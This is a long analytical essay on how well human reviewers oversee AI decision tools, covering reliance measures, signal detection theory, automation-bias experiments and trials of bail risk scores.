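Suppose an AI produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, or 20, and wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones, or 19. That leaves 49 errors, 30 that the reviewer missed and 19 that the reviewer introduced, so reviewing all 1,000 outputs has reduced the total by one. Participants in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had the same catch rate, overriding 40.0% of wrong AI advice when it came without explanations.

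Several measures also require the reviewer's first answers. Suppose the reviewer, working alone, gets right 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of the cases it gets wrong. The reviewer and the AI then disagree on 230 cases, with the reviewer right in 40 and the AI right in 190. After seeing the AI's output, the reviewer keeps the first answer in 20 of the 40 and in 19 of the 190, and switches in the rest.

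| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 961 ÷ 1,000 = 96.1% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 191 ÷ 230 = 83.0% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | 171 ÷ 190 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% |

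The agreement and switch rates measure how much someone relies on the AI, not whether they should. Another reviewer could also switch 191 times but give up all 40 of the right first answers. That reviewer would have the same two rates but end with 89 errors.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to address this problem. They report the two together because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance. A design change can also improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

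Many tools give a number instead of a yes or no, and then researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If a call worker first puts a child's risk at 40 out of 100, sees a score of 80 and settles on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. Like the switch rate, it can show whether the person was right to change their estimate only if researchers calculate it separately for good and bad advice.

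Even "over-reliance" has several definitions. The reviewer in the example accepted 30 of the AI's 50 errors, or 60%. In 10 of those cases, the reviewer's own first answer was also wrong. If we exclude them, the reviewer gave up 20 of 40 right answers, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides those 20 cases by all 230 initial disagreements, which gives 9%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from two experiments should therefore check what the researchers divided by.

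Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies use the "traditional" view, which considers only whether people end up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The other two use the "dominance" view developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which considers whether the AI's influence made a decision better or worse. Correcting a wrong first answer by following the AI counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view, but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

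### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

Signal detection theory combines a reviewer's catch rate with their false-alarm rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses it in two online experiments on checking information that an AI has extracted.

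The theory assumes that every output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and overturns whatever exceeds it. If "this output is wrong" is the signal, the hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. Two quantities then describe the reviewer:

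sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. In the example, z(0.40) is about −0.25 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, so d′ is about 1.80 and c is about 1.15.

Sensitivity (d′) is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A d′ of 1.8 means that the average wrong output seems 1.8 standard deviations more suspicious than the average right one, while zero would mean that the reviewer couldn't tell them apart. The criterion is how much suspicion the reviewer requires before acting. At zero, this threshold would be halfway between the two averages. At 1.15, it is slightly above the average for wrong outputs, so the reviewer misses most errors.

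Because errors are rare here, the best criterion for a reviewer with this sensitivity is even higher, at about 1.64, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The reviewer would then catch only 11 or 12 errors but wrongly overturn about 5 right outputs, leaving about 44 errors instead of 49. So a reviewer who misses 60% of errors can still be overturning too many outputs, and a reminder to be more vigilant could make the results worse. The best criterion would be lower if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as it might in a report of child abuse.

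Better sensitivity would help at any error rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that stop people from noticing the relevant cues, including poor interfaces and too little time, attention, motivation or training. An agency can change most of these, whereas telling people to be stricter only moves the threshold.

If a reviewer in a small test finds all five planted errors, the hit rate is 100% and d′ becomes infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds half a hit to the number of hits and one to the number of planted errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. They recommend the same correction for false alarms.

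Researchers also disagree about what to count as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* considers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. These definitions give the reviewer in the example a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 50%, and a d′ of about 1.28 instead of 1.80.

### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

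Guo and colleagues think the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't distinguish between two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure the losses from each problem separately by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the AI's answer and the person's first answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

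In the example, the AI alone gets 950 cases right and the reviewer alone gets 800. The baseline is the higher of these, 950. The AI and the reviewer are both wrong in only 10 cases, so the ideal decision-maker gets 990 right if the files always contain enough to settle a disagreement. Combining the AI and the reviewer can therefore add at most 40 right answers to the baseline.

Now suppose the ideal decision-maker has to follow the AI in exactly 191 disagreements, as the reviewer did. They would follow it in the 190 where it is right and in one where it is wrong, for a total of 989. The reviewer actually got 951. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the possible gain:

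reliance loss = (990 − 989) ÷ 40 = 2.5%

discrimination loss = (989 − 951) ÷ 40 = 95%

The remaining 2.5% is the reviewer's gain. Almost all of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, though a manager who saw only the 30 missed errors might conclude that the reviewer trusts it too much.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance far less than their difficulty in telling when to follow it. They also reanalysed a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers. Such an experiment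 is very unlikely to show people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

The measure depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could know. If nothing in the file distinguishes a wrong output from a right one, nobody could reach 990, and some of the discrimination loss is unavoidable. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate. Their "right" amount of reliance also assumes a reviewer who makes the best possible use of the file. Signal detection theory starts from the reviewer's actual ability, so it favours following the AI more often in the same example.

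### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trust and willingness to rely on an AI had a correlation of 0.425 with how much people followed its advice, which means the scores explained about 18% of the variation in how much people did so. The correlation also doesn't show whether people were right to follow the advice. Someone who accepts every output, right or wrong, might well score high on both measures.

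Questionnaires can miss changes in behaviour. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, participants' relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, but their average trust rating hardly changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 out of 7. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes, citing earlier research, that people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

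Questions that measure only trust are also hard to write. For the Army research, Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a questionnaire for soldiers that compared AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as providing covering fire. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in related ways. One group contained positive statements about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the team expected. The team concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, and suggested that some confusing questions may have been the cause. Questionnaires and interviews can still help explain why people ignore a tool, once other evidence has shown that they do.

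### From the laboratory to the job

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, mostly people recruited online, and many gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. This could bias the results in either direction. A caseworker may spot errors that a novice would miss, but may also be quicker to reject correct advice, as experienced forecasters were in research by Logg and colleagues.

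Error rates in experiments are often far above those at work. Suppose the reviewer in the example joined an experiment where half of the outputs were wrong, and chose the best threshold for that error rate. With the same sensitivity, the reviewer would catch 82% of the errors and overturn 18% of the right outputs. If the reviewer kept that threshold in a job where 5% of outputs are wrong, about 184 out of 1,000 final decisions would be wrong, compared with 50 if nobody had reviewed the outputs. In practice, most reviewers would probably become less suspicious, and their catch rate would fall. An agency therefore shouldn't copy a catch rate from an experiment into a safety argument. Sensitivity is more likely to carry over, though it may also decline if people stop looking closely.

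High error rates in AI advice also affect how researchers should interpret their results. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the advice was right only half the time, while participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Ignoring the advice entirely would not have lowered their accuracy on average, yet the researchers regarded the control group's relative AI reliance of 30% as a sign of severe under-reliance.

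Low stakes may lead experiments to exaggerate how readily people accept wrong outputs, because a participant who loses 12 cents for a mistake has little reason to check carefully. But being watched and expecting errors probably makes participants more careful than they are at work. Because these effects work in opposite directions, researchers can't correct laboratory results by a standard amount. Most sessions are also too short for people to become bored or complacent, or to learn a system's weaknesses.

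A more basic problem is that the standard design doesn't measure omission errors. The AI gives advice on every case and the participant has to respond to it, so participants never have to notice a problem the AI missed. To measure omission errors, researchers have to include cases where the AI fails to flag a real problem, and compare how often people notice it with and without the AI. Simulators are well suited to this when the task is monitoring, but for office work someone has to write the cases.

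### Designing a test for a particular use

*Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for planning human interaction evaluations, which study people using a model rather than the model by itself. Of the 21 existing evaluations it examines, few targeted a specific population or justified their choice of participants, and most tested a single model or a single type of task.

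Their framework has three stages. Evaluators first identify the risk and decide whether to measure it in absolute terms, against a baseline such as unaided people, or as the risk remaining after safeguards. They then describe the context of use, including who could be harmed, who the users are, which model they have and what they do with it. Last, they choose the evaluation parameters by deciding whether to study the final result or the process that led to it, and how to measure it.

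Ibrahim and colleagues outline an example test of over-reliance in hiring. One group of hiring managers would work alone, and another would use a chatbot to summarise applications, look up information and score candidates. The evaluators would record how long managers wait between queries, how many follow-up questions they ask after a recommendation, and the weight of advice when the chatbot is right and when it is wrong. They would also ask managers whether they regret their decisions. The example focuses mainly on harm to the manager, such as regret and loss of autonomy. A public agency would usually worry more about harm to the applicant, which the framework also allows for.

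The Home Office could use the same stages to test its asylum summaries. The risk would be that a caseworker refuses a claim because the summary omitted a material fact, even though the full interview record was available. The context would be trained caseworkers with their normal time per case. For the parameters, evaluators could remove known facts from some summaries and measure how often caseworkers recover them, whether they open the interview record, and what they decide. A second group would work from the full interview record alone, to show how often caseworkers miss the same facts without a summary.

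A test like this takes caseworkers away from a backlog, and the agency might have to repeat it for other tools and other groups of staff. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the same difficulty for regulators. Checklists are simple but may not work, while empirical tests across many settings take a lot of resources.

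## Which error is more common: accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice

In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people followed most of the wrong instructions a computer gave them. In more recent experiments with Dutch citizens and civil servants, roughly nine in ten people disregarded a computer's score when other evidence contradicted it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differed in where people had to look for the contrary evidence, how well they could do the task alone, and what the researchers counted as an error.

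### Students and pilots in simulators

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight trials in a flight simulation, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

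The trials contained 100 events. The aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

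These students underrated the aid but still followed it when it was wrong. They estimated that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the scores were 83.0 and 71.9. On the 12 events where it failed, they were 5.6 and 11.8. Students with the aid therefore gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would lower students' total scores.

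Accepting wrong advice was the more common error here. Students with the aid made errors on fewer than 6% of the events it handled correctly, but followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

In Skitka's next experiment, 48 pairs of students did no better than 48 students working alone. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six events the system did not flag. The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. An agency might likewise see no improvement from adding a second reviewer who has their own caseload.

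Professional pilots have also accepted wrong advice from a computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

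In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays for both omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were liable to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An agency therefore can't establish whether its reviewers check the evidence just by asking them.

People might follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look and give it too little weight. Skitka tested this with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students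 mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the people in the simulator had failed to look at the other evidence. But the written task was much easier, because the students didn't have to keep a joystick on target while deciding.

### West Point cadets and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Sweden, Russia and China, identified aircraft. A later West Point paper by Kahn and colleagues compares the result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. On such a curve, people with a little experience of AI over-rely on it more, and people with greater experience are better calibrated.

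Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in experience, so their curve doesn't show whether a short introductory course would make an agency's cautious staff overconfident. It also provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The West Point experiment used the same task. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, five fairly easy and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each.

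In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. These conditions varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

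Kahn and colleagues measured errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The two groups rejected right advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

The paper also gives higher rates for following wrong advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants, but they are higher mainly because the model includes only trials in which the advice was wrong. The lower rates appear to be shares of all easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong. If about half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 errors in 258 trials would be a rate of 7.8%, close to the adjusted figure.

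By the same arithmetic, the figures for rejecting right advice are also doubtful. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, the 229 counted as rejections would be 89% of them, which is hard to believe. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of these trials they had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. The paper says the analysis covers advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals look too large for that. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many first answers agreed with the AI.

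The evidence for a difference in following wrong advice is stronger, but military training may not be the cause. Cadets were much better at the task to begin with. The public's practice accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The groups also differed in sex, with women making up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public sample.

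A clear difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice accuracy, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in AI, so the sex ratio is an unlikely explanation. But background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that the cadets' education in AI explains the difference. The model might have missed an effect that rises and then falls as background in AI increases, as on Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

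Every cadet took part in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022, so no adjustment can remove the difference in timing. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that ordinary people's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much. But the public might also have become warier after three years of news about chatbot mistakes. Giving the same test to American university students in 2025 would have helped to settle this and removed the difference in nationality.

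Another possibility is that cadets had more confidence in their first answers. They changed their minds little more than half as often as the public, and were about as reluctant to follow a human analyst as an AI. They did respond to information about testing, switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that cadets could spot mistakes, because the description of the adviser varied independently of whether the advice was right.

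Like most advice experiments, this one could not measure omission errors, so it does not show whether cadets would have done better than Skitka's students at catching events the aid missed.

### Dutch citizens and civil servants

In three experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), participants acted as school board members and chose which of three new teachers would not have her contract renewed. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation.

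Few participants followed the score. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% followed it when it came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% for the algorithm and 9.5% for the consultants. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants from national and local government, including defence and the police, they were 4.8% for the algorithm and 8.6% for the consultants.

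Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency towards automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more than a human expert. However, the teachers in the study were fictional, so neither choice was wrong. Participants had also read that the scores were 95% accurate, and a reader who accepts that figure could argue that most of them were rejecting good advice.

The way information was presented may partly explain why these results differ from those of the simulator studies. The Dutch participants saw the score and the written evaluation side by side in one table, much as Skitka's students saw both readings in the written scenario, and neither group generally preferred the computer. Familiarity with automation may also contribute, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest, because pilots have long used reliable automation while many of the Dutch participants had little experience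 of algorithms.

The second and third experiments also varied one teacher's name. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one, the share of citizens who followed the score rose from 8.6% to 12.3%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The effect was no stronger for the algorithm than for the consultants. The evidence is fairly weak, since the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes its direction in advance.

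Among civil servants the effect was reversed. 5.0% followed the score against the teacher with a Moroccan surname, and 8.3% followed it against the teacher with a Dutch surname. They were surveyed in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to bias. The civil servants may also have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a government-owned research programme.

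If selective adherence occurs at work, the same official could accept wrong advice about a minority claimant and reject right advice about everyone else, and an average across all cases would not show this.

### How the tool fails, and who is watching

People rely differently on a tool that misses problems than on one that raises false alarms. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. Participants acted on alerts more often when the aid tended to miss collisions than when it tended to give false alarms. With the false-alarm-prone aid, they were more willing to assume that all was well when it gave no alert. Their trust fell by a similar amount in both cases.

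Staff have good reason to doubt alerts from a tool that often raises false alarms, such as a fraud detector whose flags are mostly wrong. They also have good reason to trust the tool when it gives no alert, because a tool that alerts too readily seldom misses a real problem. The alert threshold an agency sets therefore influences which mistakes its staff will make.

Expertise, or at least people's sense of their own, also matters. In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with and without verdicts from GPT-4. In each set of 20 cases, GPT-4 was right in 16 and wrong in 4. The table converts participants' error rates into average errors per set for the condition in which GPT-4 gave a verdict without an explanation.

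| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong (4 cases) | Errors where the AI was right (16 cases) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors without AI | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Tutors with AI | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Lay people without AI | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Lay people with AI | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Tutors made more errors by rejecting the AI's right advice than by accepting its wrong advice. With its help, they were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 21% of those where it was right, but the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. Lay people made more of their errors when the AI was wrong. They followed it more than tutors did and its mistakes hurt them more, but they made fewer errors in total.

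The rows without AI show that some of these errors would have happened anyway. This is also an imperfect test of expertise, because the tutors were no more accurate than lay people when working alone and were 17 years younger on average. They may have had the confidence of specialists without much extra skill at this task.

People also care how their reliance looks to others. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After giving a first answer for each image, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. A personnel specialist would later assess them, and good assessments improved their chances of better-paid work. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's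 answer.

Workers relied on the AI less when their reliance was visible. They switched to its answer in 26.2% of rounds instead of 30.5%, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Almog would expect about the same loss if they had overridden the AI at random slightly more often, so they had not become more selective. Yet every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the worker would be at the same task with the same help.

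Almog found that workers feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. The fear was reasonable. When some of them later assessed other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate workers.

Even workers whose reliance on the AI was private rejected a lot of good advice. They kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements, although they were right only 55% of the time when working alone. Across the experiment, out of every 100 rounds, the AI was right in 85 and workers disagreed with it in about 47. They agreed in only the other 53, so the AI must have been right in at least 32 of the disagreements.

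A government office could push its officials toward either error. If managers look down on officials who always agree with an AI tool, some may reject good advice to look independent. If officials have to justify each rejection but not each acceptance, as Privacy International says of the Home Office's IPIC tool, they have a reason to agree with the tool.

### What to expect from officials

Which error is more common depends on the situation. People seem most likely to accept wrong advice when they are busy, find the task hard, and have to search for evidence against the advice. They seem more likely to reject right advice when they have already formed a view, consider themselves competent, have seen many false alarms, or think that agreeing will make them look weak. Israeli military personnel's strong aversion to an AI targeting aid, mentioned earlier, may be an example of the second pattern.

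By this reasoning, a caseworker who reads an AI summary of an asylum interview is like Skitka's students, because the contrary evidence is in a transcript that the caseworker may never open. A child welfare worker who sees a risk score just after listening to a call is more like the Dutch participants. I expect the caseworker to make mostly omission errors and the child welfare worker to reject more advice, but these predictions are based on studies that used students, online workers and fictional teachers.

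A study could settle the question by randomly assigning serving officials to handle their usual files with or without the tool, at their normal pace. Independent experts would establish the right answer for a sample of files, including some where the tool had missed a problem. Some officials would see contrary evidence beside the tool's output, while others would have to open the file to find it. The researchers could also vary whether managers see how often each official agrees with the tool. To test the claim about training, they would need to train a random half of the officials and test everyone in the same month.

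The study would have to be large. Estimating how often officials accept the tool's errors, to within five percentage points, could take nearly 400 wrong outputs. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, that means almost 8,000 files. The study would need more files if some officials are much more careful than others, and fewer if researchers planted errors.

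## Whether officials decide better with AI than without it

People can follow a lot of wrong advice from an automated aid and still do better with it than without it, as Skitka's students did. To judge whether a tool improves decisions, evaluators have to compare the final results, and the answer depends on what they compare the tool with.

Researchers compare people using AI with two baselines. Augmentation means that they do better than people working alone, and synergy means that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Suppose officials decide 70% of cases correctly by themselves, the AI alone gets 90% right, and officials using the AI get 85% right. This is augmentation but not synergy, because officials using the AI do 15 points better than officials alone but five points worse than the AI alone. A supplier could truthfully advertise the gain, while a critic of human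 review could cite the loss.

If the law requires a person to decide, an agency can judge whether an AI tool is worth buying by comparing officials who use it with officials who don't. But an agency that calls human review a safeguard, as DWP does, implies that officials catch the model's mistakes. To test that, it has to compare officials using the AI with the AI alone.

### The average of many experiments

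*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, to compare results across different tasks. People using AI did better than people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a normal curve, that puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

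The result depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as officials do when they approve or refuse a claim, the combination did 0.27 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that in creative tasks the AI can fill in routine material while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person usually had the final choice.

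Who was better at the task alone mattered even more. When people were better, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

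If a newer model classified the same birds with 95% accuracy, people would be less accurate than the model, and their corrections might well start to lower the score. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updated the evidence in October 2026 with studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people using AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. That deficit is larger than in the earlier review, although the margins of error overlap. In decision tasks, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone. Peer review takes time, so most of these experiments probably used weaker models than agencies can buy today.

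Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the AI's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges who set bail have to predict what someone will do, and their decision affects whether anyone finds out if the prediction was right. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to demand a cash deposit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real decisions of this kind.

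The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the score for everyone but gave it to the judge only in cases with even numbers. A clerk assigned the case numbers in order of arrival.

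In the preliminary data on 1,891 people, the judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without scores and 705 of the 948 in the group with them. The scores did change some decisions, since the judge agreed with the recommendation 76% of the time with scores and 70% without. But in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

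Accuracy is hard to measure in bail decisions because the judge's decision determines which outcomes appear in the data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If someone released on a signature bond commits a crime, the records can show it, but when the judge demands cash, nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. Some people stay in jail because they can't pay, and their clean records while in jail don't show how they would have behaved if released.

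Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get around this problem. Because of it, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and appears in the records as a success, or faces an unnecessary demand for cash. If the share of successes is one percentage point higher in one group, the share of unnecessary demands must be about one point lower. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in unnecessary demands between the groups, even though nobody knows how many the judge made in either.

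In the preliminary data, 52.4% of people in the group without scores got a signature bond and had no new crime recorded, compared with 53.1% in the group with scores. Unnecessary demands for cash therefore fell by about 0.7 points. Releases that ended in a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Altogether, the judge made wrong decisions about 1.7 points less often with the score, but chance could easily produce a gap this small. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points fewer wrong decisions to 5.5 points more.

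The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate how it would have done. When the judge released someone against its recommendation, they could see from the records what happened next. When the judge demanded cash from someone the algorithm would have released without it, they couldn't know what that person would have done, so they calculated the best and worst possible results. Even with this uncertainty, they found that the algorithm alone would have demanded cash when it was unnecessary more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a 2024 language model far weaker than current ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts about each person.

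This doesn't necessarily mean the score ranks people badly. The formula also sets the cutoff between release and cash bail, and a more lenient cutoff would have reduced unnecessary demands for cash but released more people who go on to offend. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge is preferable to the algorithm if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 35% as bad as a release that ends in violence.

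Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. This result is less favorable to judges than the Dane County comparison, but it covers only overrides, whereas that comparison covers all of the judge's decisions. The algorithms may also differ in quality.

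The Public Safety Assessment had more effect in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from four counties, where judges decided from files without a hearing. Judges released about 18% of people without cash bail when the score was hidden from them, and about 24% when they saw it. A score may influence judges more when no defence lawyer is there to speak. The Utah judges were also much harsher than the recommendations, which left more room for the score to make them more lenient.

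Whether the judges decided better with the score depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The greater that harm, the stronger the case for showing them the score. Imai and colleagues also question the usual definition of a correct decision. It classes someone who would commit a crime with or without cash bail as high-risk, even though requiring cash bail from that person would not prevent the crime.

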